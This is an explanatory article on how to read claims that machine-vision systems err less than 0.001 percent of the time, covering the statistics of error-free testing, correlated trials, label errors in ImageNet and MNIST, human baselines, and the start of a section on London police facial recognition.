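# Machine vision error rates compared with human error: how to read claims of failure below 0.001 percent

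## What an error rate is and how much testing 0.001 percent requires

Machine vision is the use of software to identify what is in an image from a camera or scanner, such as a face from a police watchlist, a scratch on a metal part, or a pedestrian on the road. Most such programs are now neural networks, which learn from large numbers of example images rather than follow rules written by a programmer. They make mistakes, and nobody can fix those mistakes one at a time. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that an engineer whose program mistakes a cat for a dog cannot find and repair a faulty line of code. The maker can instead state how often the program fails.

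Police forces, biometric vendors, inspection firms and makers of self-driving cars publish error rates for machine vision, some of them near or below 0.001 percent, which is 1 in 100,000. They often include a much higher error rate for people. These two percentages alone cannot establish that the machine does the same work more reliably, though it may in a given case. The reader also needs to know what was counted, how often, and under which conditions.

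### Errors and opportunities for error

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and it has no meaning until both are defined. The unit of count, meaning one opportunity, may be a frame of video, an object, a face, a pair of images, an hour of operation or a mile of road. The choice of unit can greatly change what a rate means. An error rate of 0.001 percent is one error in 100,000 opportunities. If the unit is a frame, a camera that takes 30 frames a second, or 108,000 an hour, will produce an error about every 56 minutes. If the unit is an hour of operation, the same rate means one error in more than eleven years of continuous running.

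Safety engineers set separate limits for failures per use and failures per hour. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the limits that the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, sets for safety equipment. A part that operates only occasionally can fail once in 10,000 uses and still meet the strictest limit, while a part in continuous operation can fail at most once in 100,000 hours to meet even the most lenient one. A detector that errs once in 100,000 trials would meet the strictest per-use limit if each trial were a use. If each trial were a video frame and every wrong frame counted as a failure, its failure rate would be about 100,000 times the most lenient hourly limit.

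But not every wrong frame causes a failure, so converting frame errors to failure events is uncertain. A car approaching an obstacle captures many frames of it. Suppose that the detector misses the obstacle in 1 frame of 1,000, and that the car brakes in time if it recognises the obstacle in either of two successive frames. If the misses are independent, the car would fail to brake in time once in a million approaches. If whatever hides the obstacle in one frame also hides it in the next, the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, use the worst case in a similar calculation, because successive sensor readings are certainly not independent and the engineer knows little about how they depend on one another.

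### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is there. Vision systems usually compute a score for each case and report a detection or a match when the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. The operator of almost any system can therefore bring one of the two rates below 0.001 percent if the other does not matter. A published rate for one kind of error is incomplete without the rate for the other kind at the same threshold.

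Biometrics, the recognition of people by face, finger or iris, has its own names for the two error rates. The false match rate is the share of pairs of images from different people that the system accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of pairs from the same person that it rejects. NIST, the US standards institute, computes both by running vendors' software on millions of comparisons and separating the scores of same-person pairs from those of different-person pairs. In NIST's example, with a sensible threshold for unlocking a phone, a random stranger might get in once in 10,000 attempts.

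Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, illustrate how many correct detections a strict setting can lose. They tested systems that detect cars using lidar, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of distance points instead of a photograph. The detectors discarded their less certain detections so that, on average over frames, no more than 1 percent of the remaining ones were wrong. Where a setting chosen under one condition still met this limit under another, it kept at most 29 percent of the correct detections, and in some cases almost none. A frame with no detections contains no wrong ones, so a detector that reports almost nothing easily meets the limit.

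Mansfield and Wayman warn in *Biometric Testing Best Practices, Version 2.01* (2002) that match rates refer to single comparisons, whereas decisions at a door or border gate apply to whole transactions. If an impostor may try three times, the rate of false acceptances per transaction can approach three times the false match rate. The difference is larger in a search, because looking up one face in a list of 10,000 people takes 10,000 comparisons. At a false match rate of 0.001 percent, and if the comparisons are independent, about 9.5 percent of searches for a person who is not on the list would return at least one wrong name.

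The base rate is the share of cases in which what the system is looking for is present. If 1 metal part in 100,000 has a crack, and a camera finds 90 percent of the cracks and wrongly flags 1 sound part in 100,000, then among ten million parts it will flag 90 of the 100 cracked parts and about 100 sound ones. More than half of its alarms will be false, although its false positive rate is 0.001 percent. If 1 part in 100 had a crack, the same camera would flag 90,000 cracked parts and about 99 sound ones. The base rate also affects how to interpret an overall error rate. With 1 cracked part in 100,000, a camera that never flagged anything would have an overall error rate of 0.001 percent, even though it would miss every crack.

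### How many trials without an error

If a system makes no errors in *n* trials, its observed error rate is zero, but its true error rate may be higher, especially when *n* is as small as ten. The useful quantity is the upper bound, the highest true error rate still compatible with the result at a stated confidence, conventionally 95 percent.

The derivation is short. Let *p* be the true error rate, and let the trials be independent, which means that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. The system gets through one trial without an error with probability 1 − *p*, and through all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. This probability falls as *p* rises. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which it has fallen to 5 percent:

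(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

After *n* trials without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. A system with a higher error rate would produce a clean test less than one time in 20. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and solving for *n* gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). Because ln 0.05 is nearly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p* for small *p*, the bound is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

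Medicine used the rule before machine vision did. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about an operation with no complications so far. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, compared the rule with the exact formula and found it satisfactory from about 30 trials on. For 10 trials, the rule gives a bound of 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent. The rule's constant is 2.3 for 90 percent confidence, 4.6 for 99 percent and 6.9 for 99.9 percent.

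*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a requirement of 2,995 error-free cases for an error limit of 1 in 1,000. A limit of 0.001 percent, which is a hundred times stricter, requires about 299,600 independent trials without an error. Raising the confidence level to 99.9 percent increases that number to about 690,000.

The more familiar formula for a margin of error doesn't help when a test records no errors. Raschka's guide to confidence intervals for machine-learning models gives the interval as *a* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), where *a* is the measured accuracy, *n* is the number of trials, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With no errors, *a* equals 1, so the margin is zero whether the test had ten trials or ten million.

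The 95 percent confidence level means that a system whose true error rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test one time in 20. It is not the probability that a particular system's error rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what there was reason to believe about the system before the test.

A single error considerably increases the number of trials needed. If a tester observes *k* errors, the bound becomes the error rate at which *k* or fewer errors would occur with a probability of 5 percent. With one error, showing a rate below 0.001 percent takes about 474,000 trials. The number also grows under much less strict limits. *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of how to certify automatic controllers, reports that showing a failure rate below 5 percent at 90 percent confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 132 with three.

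A test that allows no errors also fails most systems that meet the limit. A system whose true rate is half the limit, 1 error in 200,000, has a (1 − 0.000005)^299,600, or about 22 percent, chance of completing 299,600 trials without an error. To pass 95 percent of the time, a system would need a true rate of about 1 in 5.8 million, roughly one fifty-eighth of the limit. A larger test that permits a few errors fixes this, as the following calculation for a limit of 0.001 percent at 95 percent confidence shows.

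| Errors permitted | Independent trials needed | Chance that a system at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299,600 | 22% |
| 1 | 474,400 | 31% |
| 2 | 629,600 | 39% |
| 3 | 775,400 | 46% |
| 12 | 1,944,000 | 82% |

The tester has to choose the row before the test begins. If a tester plans for no errors, sees one, extends the test to 474,400 trials, then sees another and extends it again, a bad system gets several chances to pass, and the true confidence drops below 95 percent.

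Claims about several conditions require more testing. A maker who claims a rate below 0.001 percent in each of ten kinds of weather is making ten claims, any of which could pass by luck. The usual correction divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error equally among them, leaving 0.5 percent for each. Each condition then needs about 530,000 error-free trials, for a total of about 5.3 million.

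Someone also has to establish the correct answer for every trial. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that a person needs between 5 and 90 minutes to label one driving image, at a cost of about 0.78 to 22.50 euros. At those prices, the answers for 299,600 images would cost between roughly 230,000 and 6.7 million euros. A large firm could afford this, but the cost partly explains why test sets of this size are rare when the answers have to be paid for.

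### Measuring the rate itself

A test of 300,000 trials with no errors puts an upper bound on the error rate but doesn't estimate it, because the true rate could be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100 million. To estimate the rate, biometric testers can use the rule of 30, which Doddington proposed. Once a test has produced at least 30 errors, the tester can be 90 percent confident that the true rate is within 30 percent of the observed one. *Biometric Testing Best Practices, Version 2.01*, by Mansfield and Wayman, gives the example of 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, which put the true rate between 0.7 and 1.3 percent with the same confidence.

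At a true error rate of 0.001 percent, a tester should expect 30 errors in 3 million trials. A count of rare errors varies from test to test by about its own square root, which for 30 is about 5.5, or 18 percent. Ninety percent of counts fall within 1.645 times that distance, or within 30 percent of the expected count. According to Iyer's table, a tester needs 386 errors to come within 10 percent of the true rate at 95 percent confidence, which would take about 38.6 million trials.

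Thirty errors in 3 million trials would not support a claim of "below 0.001 percent", because the observed rate would equal the limit and the true rate could be as high as 0.0013 percent. With 30 errors, the claim would need about 4.07 million trials. Iyer adds that the rule does not require testing to continue until the thirtieth error, since the size of the test would then depend on chance and nobody could plan for it.

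### Trials that resemble each other

All these numbers are correct only if the trials are independent, and images rarely are. For example, two successive frames of a video show the same car in the same light from almost the same place. If the detector gets one right, it will very probably get the other right too, so the second frame adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians handle this with a correction factor, the design effect. If the trials come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same group, the design effect is

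1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of trials by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that would provide as much information. If *r* is 0, the effective sample size equals the actual number of trials. If *r* is 1, all trials in a group succeed or fail together, so each group counts as one trial.

A test with 300,000 frames and no errors would be just enough to support a claim of 0.001 percent if the frames were independent. Suppose instead that they come from 1,000 video clips of 300 frames each, ten seconds at 30 frames a second, with a correlation of 0.1 within each clip. The design effect is then 1 + 299 × 0.1 = 30.9, which reduces the effective sample size to about 9,700. The upper bound on the error rate becomes 3/9,700, or about 0.03 percent, thirty times the claimed rate. Restoring the original bound would take about 31,000 clips. A correlation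 of 0.1 is modest, and even one of 0.01 would reduce the effective sample size to about 75,000.

The tester cannot measure *r* if the test produces no errors, because identical outcomes have no variation to correlate. The value must come from other data or an assumption. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that driving images are strongly correlated if the car has moved less than a metre between them and hardly correlated after ten metres, which they acknowledge is an ad hoc choice. The cautious alternative is to count each recording as a single trial.

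Patel and Jung show how much depends on this choice. They checked 240 times whether a setting chosen under one condition, such as near distance or clear weather, kept wrong detections within a limit under another. They could answer yes or no in 168 cases when they counted every frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted whole recordings. One of their two public data sets, nuScenes, has 6,019 frames for such a test but only 150 recordings, and a limit of 1 percent requires 299 error-free recordings. A limit of 0.001 percent would require about 299,600 recordings of 20 seconds each, or about 1,660 hours, and recordings from the same vehicle on the same day would still not be fully independent.

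Test images can be grouped by person as well as by clip. Mansfield and Wayman caution in *Biometric Testing Best Practices, Version 2.01* that ten pairs of images from each of 100 people are not equivalent to one pair from each of 1,000. But they do not advise against testing the same person repeatedly. They estimate that a laboratory could, with the same effort, collect one attempt from each of 240 volunteers or six attempts from each of 200. By the design effect, the 1,200 repeated attempts give more information about the error rate than the 240 single ones if the correlation between one person's attempts is below 0.8.

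Comparisons between different people need particular care because their number grows with the square of the number of volunteers. Only 775 people form 299,925 pairs, which would be enough to support a claim of a false match rate below 0.001 percent if the pairs were independent. But each person appears in 774 of those pairs, and at most 387 pairs can be formed without using anyone twice. The full set of pairs contains more information than those 387, but far less than 299,925 independent comparisons would.

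### Wrong answer keys and changed conditions

A label error is a wrong or disputable answer in the test set's own answer key. A few label errors do little harm at ordinary error rates, but at 0.001 percent they can outnumber the system's real errors. If 1 label in 1,000 is wrong, a key with 300,000 answers contains 300 mistakes, and a perfect system would appear to make 300 errors when supporting the claim requires none. Mansfield and Wayman observed in 2002 that mistakes in collecting biometric data, such as a volunteer presenting the wrong finger, may easily exceed those of the device under test. Missing labels can also make correct detections count as errors. In one of the settings that Patel and Jung examined, 1,536 of the detections counted as wrong overlapped no labelled object of another class and little or nothing of a labelled car. Some may have been real cars that no annotator had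 marked, but nobody has measured how many. Testers often respond by re-examining the system's apparent errors. If they do not also re-examine a sample of its apparent successes, they remove the label errors that count against the system and keep those that count in its favour. The scale of the problem in well-known test sets, including ImageNet, can be measured.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions tested and the conditions of use. It can be just a different mixture of cases. Wiesbrock imagines a program that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Without any counting error, a tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will report an accuracy of 94 percent, and one who uses the opposite mixture will report 86 percent. With cats and dogs in the proportions he assumes for Germany, the figure is 90.7 percent. The cases may also become harder. On KITTI, a public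 collection of driving recordings, Patel and Jung found that 34 percent of their detector's unfiltered detections at near distance were wrong, and 76 percent of those farther away. In *Fundamental Issues in Biometric Performance Testing*, Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield recall that the US Biometric Consortium was already asking in 1994 why biometric performance in the field differs from performance in the laboratory, often by orders of magnitude.

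The upper bound does not protect against any of this. It applies only to the population from which the tester drew the trials, and only if the draw was random. Increasing *n* brings the bound closer to the error rate of that population, which may be the wrong one. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that most image collections are not random samples, because their makers choose a list of categories and fill it from search engines or whatever photographs are at hand. They conclude that there is little statistical foundation for judging vision systems by such test sets. They also ask whether a billion images could be enough when there are 10^20 possible images, but this argument is weaker. The formula for the bound does not include population size, so 299,600 random draws are as informative about 10^20 images as about 10^9. The problem is how the makers select the images. A random sample is feasible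 where a process generates the images, and Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of every X-ray that one hospital takes in a year. The result then holds for that hospital, as long as its patients and machines stay much the same.

The bound also does not cover deliberate attacks. ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, expressly excludes people who try to subvert the system. A false match rate for strangers who make no effort to deceive therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a determined impostor would succeed. For statistical purposes, a software update also creates a different system, and the old trials apply to it only by assumption.

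### What a human baseline has to state

A human baseline is the error rate measured for a specified group of people on a specified task under specified conditions. Without these details, a machine's error rate can't be meaningfully compared with "human error". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires details that are also relevant outside chemistry: the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any important differences from the test the machine took.

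The human error rate depends on who is tested. A trained examiner and a student may have very different error rates on the same photographs, and the average member of a group will do worse than its best member or a panel that votes. A firm that wants to replace its inspectors needs to know their error rate, not that of volunteers from the internet.

The human and the machine should be given the same images and the same permitted answers, and their errors should be counted in the same unit. A police officer who watches a crowd for twenty faces and a program that compares each passing face with a watchlist may serve the same purpose, but the officer keeps no record of the faces he considered and dismissed, so his error rate has no obvious denominator. People also have a threshold, even if nobody has set it for them. A cautious inspector rejects more sound parts and misses fewer cracks than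 a lenient one. If the human or the machine has the lower false positive rate and the other has the lower false negative rate, neither has the lower error rate overall until someone decides how to weight the two kinds of error.

The statement should include time and incentives because both alter the result. An error rate for people given two seconds per image measures something different from one for people with unlimited time and a colleague to consult. Pay per image rewards speed, whereas an inspector who is held responsible for a missed crack has reason to check again. Mansfield and Wayman note that bored volunteers grow careless. They were writing about people who present their faces and fingers to a device, but nothing suggests that people who sort images all day are different.

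The tester must also explain how the correct answers were determined. The best source is one independent of both the machine and the people it is compared with, such as a laboratory analysis of a tissue sample or an identity document checked when the photograph was taken. If the answer key is the majority opinion of several experts, an expert who disagrees with the majority is marked wrong even when he is right. A machine trained on such majority opinions has an advantage on this test that it would not have if its answers were compared with the facts.

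The human error rate also has a margin of error, usually a wide one. If people make 5 errors in 100 independent trials, their true error rate may lie anywhere between about 1.6 and 11.3 percent. Showing that people err less than once in 100,000 times would take the same 299,600 error-free trials that a machine needs, or more than 400 hours of work at five seconds per image. Human baselines are in practice much smaller, so they can show that people err often but hardly ever that they err as rarely as the best machines are said to. It is also wrong to compare an upper bound for one side with an observed rate for the other. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a paper on medical risk, warns that decision makers who mix the rule of three with other methods can reach incoherent comparisons. If a system makes no errors in 300 trials and a person makes 2, the system's upper bound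 is 1 percent and the person's observed rate is 0.67 percent. Ranking the person ahead on those two numbers would be a mistake, because the person's upper bound is about 2.1 percent.

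## ImageNet and handwritten digits: beating a human score on a public test set

The most widely publicised human baseline in machine vision is an error rate of 5.1 percent on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. It comes from one person tested on 1,500 images. At least two programs did better in 2015, the year of the first claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet.

ImageNet contains more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and crowd workers labelled the photographs. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 of the categories. The organisers gave every team the same 1.2 million or so training images and 50,000 validation images with public labels, then scored the entries on 100,000 test images whose labels they kept private. According to *Introduction to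 Computer Vision* (2026), the winner's top-5 error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 16.4 percent in 2012, 6.7 percent in 2014 and 2.25 percent in 2017, when the organisers retired this part of the contest. A program makes a top-5 error when the labelled category is not among the five it names for an image.

### The annotator behind the 5.1 percent

The contest's organisers measured the human error rate with two annotators. One practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500, while the other practised on 100 and labelled 258 (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, 2020). The 5.1 percent figure is the error rate of the first annotator, who used an interface that displayed 13 example photographs beside the name of each category.

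An error rate of 5.1 percent on 1,500 images means 76 or 77 errors, so the annotator's true error rate could be between about 4.1 and 6.4 percent. That range accounts only for chance in the selection of images. It doesn't include differences between people, and two annotators are too few to measure those well.

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error rate of 4.94 percent on the 100,000 test images and called it the first published instance of surpassing humans on this task. The lead over the annotator was 0.16 percentage points, far less than the uncertainty in the annotator's own score. The result also came from combining the outputs of six neural networks. The best single network had an error rate of 5.71 percent on the validation images, higher than that of the annotator, who had worked alone. Later that year, a network called ResNet won the contest with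 an error rate of 3.57 percent. *Introduction to Computer Vision* incorrectly names ResNet as the first to beat the human figure, though it was the first of the two to do so by more than chance in the human test could easily explain.

### Why top-5 naming is an odd test of sight

ImageNet tests specialised vocabulary as well as sight. Of its 1,000 categories, 118 are breeds of dog. Most people can recognise a komondor, a large dog with a corded white coat, as a dog but cannot name the breed, which counts as an error. The organisers found that their annotators failed mostly because they could not tell similar species or breeds apart or did not remember that a suitable category existed. A program trained on more than a million labelled examples has no difficulty with the list of categories, and those examples include many komondors.

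The test allows five guesses because many photographs show several things. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a wedding picture with a gown, a suit and a bow tie in the foreground, for which the only answer counted as correct is "picket fence". A viewer allowed one guess can describe such a picture accurately and will often still be marked wrong. But allowing five guesses makes some other images too easy. ImageNet has five categories of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can list all five and be marked right without telling them apart. When Shankar and colleagues checked the answers of 72 models by hand, they found that the median model's official one-guess accuracy was 8.9 percentage points too low and its five-guess accuracy 7.4 points too high.

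Error rates also varied widely between categories. The system in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* made no errors in 113 categories, but it missed 49 percent of letter openers, 38 percent of spotlights and 36 percent of restaurants. The claim of superhuman vision went further than its makers did. They wrote that their result did not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision in general, because machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects that people recognize easily.

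### Five people against 72 models

The experiment by Shankar and colleagues is a much better comparison. Three team members first reviewed 182,597 distinct answers that the 72 models had given on 40,683 images, and marked each as right or wrong, so an image could have several right answers. Five team members then trained by practising on the categories they found hardest, consulting the American Kennel Club's breed descriptions and writing a 400-page labelling guide. Over 28 days, each gave one answer for each of the same 2,000 images. Half the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that other researchers had built by the same method. The median time per image was 26 seconds, but some images took up to 40 minutes.

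The table gives error rates in percent, with any correct answer accepted. "Objects" are the 590 categories of inanimate things.

| | ImageNet, all | ImageNetV2, all | ImageNet, objects | ImageNetV2, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a common model | 15.8 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 27.2 |
| FixRes, the best model | 4.5 | 10.4 | 5.0 | 10.9 |
| Person A | 8.1 | 8.9 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Person B | 5.3 | 6.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
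| Person C | 3.8 | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Person D | 4.3 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Person E | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

Across all ImageNet categories, the best model of 2020 did better than two people and worse than three, though it and person D were only 0.2 points apart. On objects, all five people made fewer errors than the model, even though its training data included a billion Instagram images. The human errors were concentrated among animals, especially dogs. Shankar and colleagues conclude that direct comparisons of accuracy may overstate machine performance.

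The experiment has weaknesses, which its authors partly acknowledge. The participants were also the researchers, and they decided which answers counted as correct. Three of them had seen the test images during the earlier review. To limit the effect, they stayed away from the data for six months, and in the final review nobody could see which answers were their own. Persons D and E, who had never seen the images, did about as well on objects as the others. A more serious limit is that all five had prepared for months, so their scores show what people can do after long study. An ordinary person would certainly do worse on the dogs.

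Even the best human error rate is far above 0.001 percent. Person C's 0.2 percent on the object images in ImageNetV2 is one error in about 590 images, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8 percent on the true error rate.

The people and the models mostly failed on different images. All five people missed the same 10 of the 2,000 images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed the same 27, of which 19 showed objects, including a cup and a nail. Two images, both of dogs, were on both lists. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 0.14 images, so some images are probably hard for both people and models. At least one person correctly labelled each of the other 25 images that all the models missed. The people also had some sense of which images were hard for them. On the three-quarters of images that they typically labelled within a minute,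 they erred on between 0.5 and 2.4 percent of the ImageNet pictures, and the best model erred on 3.8 percent.

### Wrong answers in the key

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets, six of them image sets. They compared each label with a trained model's predictions and flagged the doubtful ones. They then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers, using only a sample of the flagged examples from the two largest sets. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it. On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in a test set were errors by this measure. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the unflagged examples.

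In ImageNet's validation set, 2,916 of the 50,000 labels (5.8 percent) failed the workers' review, though not all of these were clear mistakes. A majority of the workers preferred the program's proposed label for 1,428 images, thought both labels fitted for 597, and thought neither fitted for 293. They reached no majority on the other 598.

MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, had the most accurate answer key of the ten test sets. Only 15 of its 10,000 test labels, or 0.15 percent, failed the check. In ten of these cases the workers agreed on a different digit, so a program could get a perfect score only by repeating the key's ten errors. A program that read every digit as the workers did would be marked wrong at least ten times, for an error rate of at least 0.1 percent, which is a hundred times 0.001 percent.

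Even if every label were correct, both test sets would be too small for any result to support a claim of failure below 0.001 percent. By the rule of three, a program that makes no errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images has an upper bound of 0.03 percent on its error rate. No errors on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would give an upper bound of 0.006 percent, which is six times the claimed rate. A program with a true error rate of 0.001 percent would make an average of 0.5 errors on the whole ImageNet validation set.

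Several groups have tried to correct ImageNet's labels. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), five people judged each proposed label, and a statistical method gave more weight to the more reliable raters. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and left 3,163 images with none. Models that were recent at the time showed substantially smaller gains on the new labels than on the old ones, evidently because some of their apparent progress had come from learning the habits of ImageNet's labellers.

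Crowd workers cannot correct labels that require expertise. In *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick worked with ecologists to examine the 13,450 validation images of wild animals. They found that 12 percent had the wrong label, and in some categories more than 90 percent did.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) had expert reviewers examine the errors that leading models still made, and merged categories that overlapped. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), about 40 percent of the apparent errors were mistakes that human reviewers could readily identify, but nearly half were valid alternative answers. The models were therefore more accurate than their scores indicated. However, because the audit started from apparent errors, it could not catch cases where a model's answer matched a wrong label.

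Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, avoided this problem by relabelling the whole validation set. They trained seven annotators, who could consult the predictions of several models. About 12 percent of the original labels were wrong, twice the share Northcutt and colleagues found. A third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8 percent showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

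Of the 48,114 images that show at least one of the categories, 4,150 have an original label that the new annotation rejects. A program that always named something actually present would disagree with all 4,150 of those labels, so it could match the original labels on at most 91.4 percent of the images. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested, matches them on 91.3 percent. Yet its error rate is 3.1 percent on the 28,685 images that show a single category and whose original label the annotators confirmed. It still scores close to the limit because it repeats some of the wrong original labels. EVA-02 matches the original label on about 43,940 images, and at most 42,570 of those matches can come from images with a sound label. It must therefore have given the same wrong answer as the original label on about 1,370 images or more, a third of the 4,150.

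A model can do this because the labels it learned from contain the same kinds of mistakes as those in the test. Northcutt and colleagues had already observed that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the best published one-guess accuracy as close to 91 percent, and EVA-02's score in 2026 is about the same. Further gains on the old labels would be weak evidence of better vision. The new labels are not perfect either, because the annotators were not experts on animals and the predictions they saw may have influenced them. But the error rate of 3.1 percent on confirmed images is a reasonable estimate of how often the best ImageNet models are wrong on fairly clean photographs, and it is about 3,000 times as high as 0.001 percent.

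### The same recipe with new photographs

By 2019, researchers had been testing their models on the same ImageNet images for most of a decade, often keeping changes that improved the score. A test set used in this way gradually becomes part of the training, and the scores may no longer hold for new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this by building a new test set with the original method. They took pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr at around the same time as the old ones, and gave crowd workers the original instructions. The new set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images. They also made 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories.

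Every model did worse, losing 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent with one guess, and from 96 to 90 percent with five, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field. The best CIFAR-10 model fell only from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6 to 4.5 percent. The lower an error rate is, the more a given loss of accuracy multiplies it. A system that really had an error rate of 0.001 percent on one set of images would have a rate about a thousand times higher on another set where its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

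Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. Repeated use of the old test set is bad practice, but there is good evidence that it did not cause most of the drop either. If it had, newer models should have lost more than older ones, since their makers had more opportunity to tune them to the old images. Recht and colleagues found the reverse. The order of the models hardly changed, and each additional point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. Fisher vectors, a method from before the era of neural networks, lost 11.0 points on ImageNet, about as much as the best network of 2018.

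Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they selected only the easiest pictures from their pool of candidates, the models regained their original accuracy almost exactly. Seemingly minor choices about which photographs to keep can move a score by more than ten points, so a lead of a point or two over a human probably doesn't mean much.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation for the drop. Volkov and colleagues took images on which two dissimilar models gave the same answer and counted how often the label differed. It differed in 4.7 percent of these cases on the relabelled ImageNet and 11.2 percent on ImageNetV2, from which they infer that at least 436 of the 10,000 new images have wrong labels. Some of these images may instead have several right answers, of which ImageNetV2 accepts only one. Labels cannot account for the whole drop, because Shankar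 and colleagues corrected the answers for both sets and still found that the models lost 5 to 8 points. None of the five people's scores changed by more than one point, so if the new images are harder, they are harder only for the models. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* still described the drop as unexplained in 2024.

Other tests differ more from ImageNet. ObjectNet, from 2019, consists of photographs of household objects taken from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, so that a program cannot rely on a frying pan being on a stove. Volkov and colleagues examined 18,574 of its images and found at least 436 wrong labels, by coincidence the same number as in ImageNetV2. Volkov and colleagues also cut the individual objects out of the original ImageNet photographs. EVA-02 recognised 91.4 percent of the full images but only 58.0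 percent of the 96,051 cut-outs. This shows how much a model's accuracy can depend on seeing the kind of picture it was trained on. It does not establish a human advantage, because many cut-outs are small and nobody measured how well people recognise them.

### General models and tests made for children

Most of the models discussed so far only sort images into categories. Newer multimodal models can also answer questions about pictures and text, but they are less accurate on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026, agreed with the old labels on 72.5 percent of the images and with the new ones on 77.6 percent. Correcting the labels raised its score by 5.1 points and EVA-02's by less than a tenth of a point, as one would expect if only EVA-02 had learned the mistakes in the old labels. Yet label errors do not explain why GPT-5.4 is so far behind, because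 even on the images with a single, confirmed label, it was wrong 19.1 percent of the time, about six times as often as EVA-02.

The same kind of model can still find errors that trained people miss. In an earlier study by members of the same group, annotators re-examined difficult images for which the older GPT-4o's labels had differed from theirs. They accepted the model's label or added it to their own in about half of these cases, and had been right in the other half. Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together label images more accurately than either does alone, which fits the small overlap between human and machine errors in the 2020 experiment.

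Multimodal models score much higher on tests that combine pictures with specialist knowledge. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 92.8 percent on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images. But an earlier study showed that a model could answer 42.9 percent of the questions without seeing the images, so a high score on such a test partly reflects knowledge and clues in the wording. Another study found that multimodal models failed to tell apart images with clearly visible differences.

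*BabyVision* is designed to test sight with as little help from language as possible. Its tasks require visual abilities that people develop before they learn to speak, and its human baseline comes from children aged 3 to 12. The 5.1 percent human error rate on ImageNet came from an adult who had practised on 500 images and could consult examples of every category. A model could beat that adult at naming dog breeds and still do worse than a small child on *BabyVision*.

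## Police live facial recognition: the 0.0003 percent false alert rate

London's Metropolitan Police says its live facial recognition system gives a false alert for 0.0003 percent of the faces it scans. Unlike ImageNet's images, faces filmed in a shopping street have no labels to check the system's answers against, because nobody knows who most of the passers-by are.

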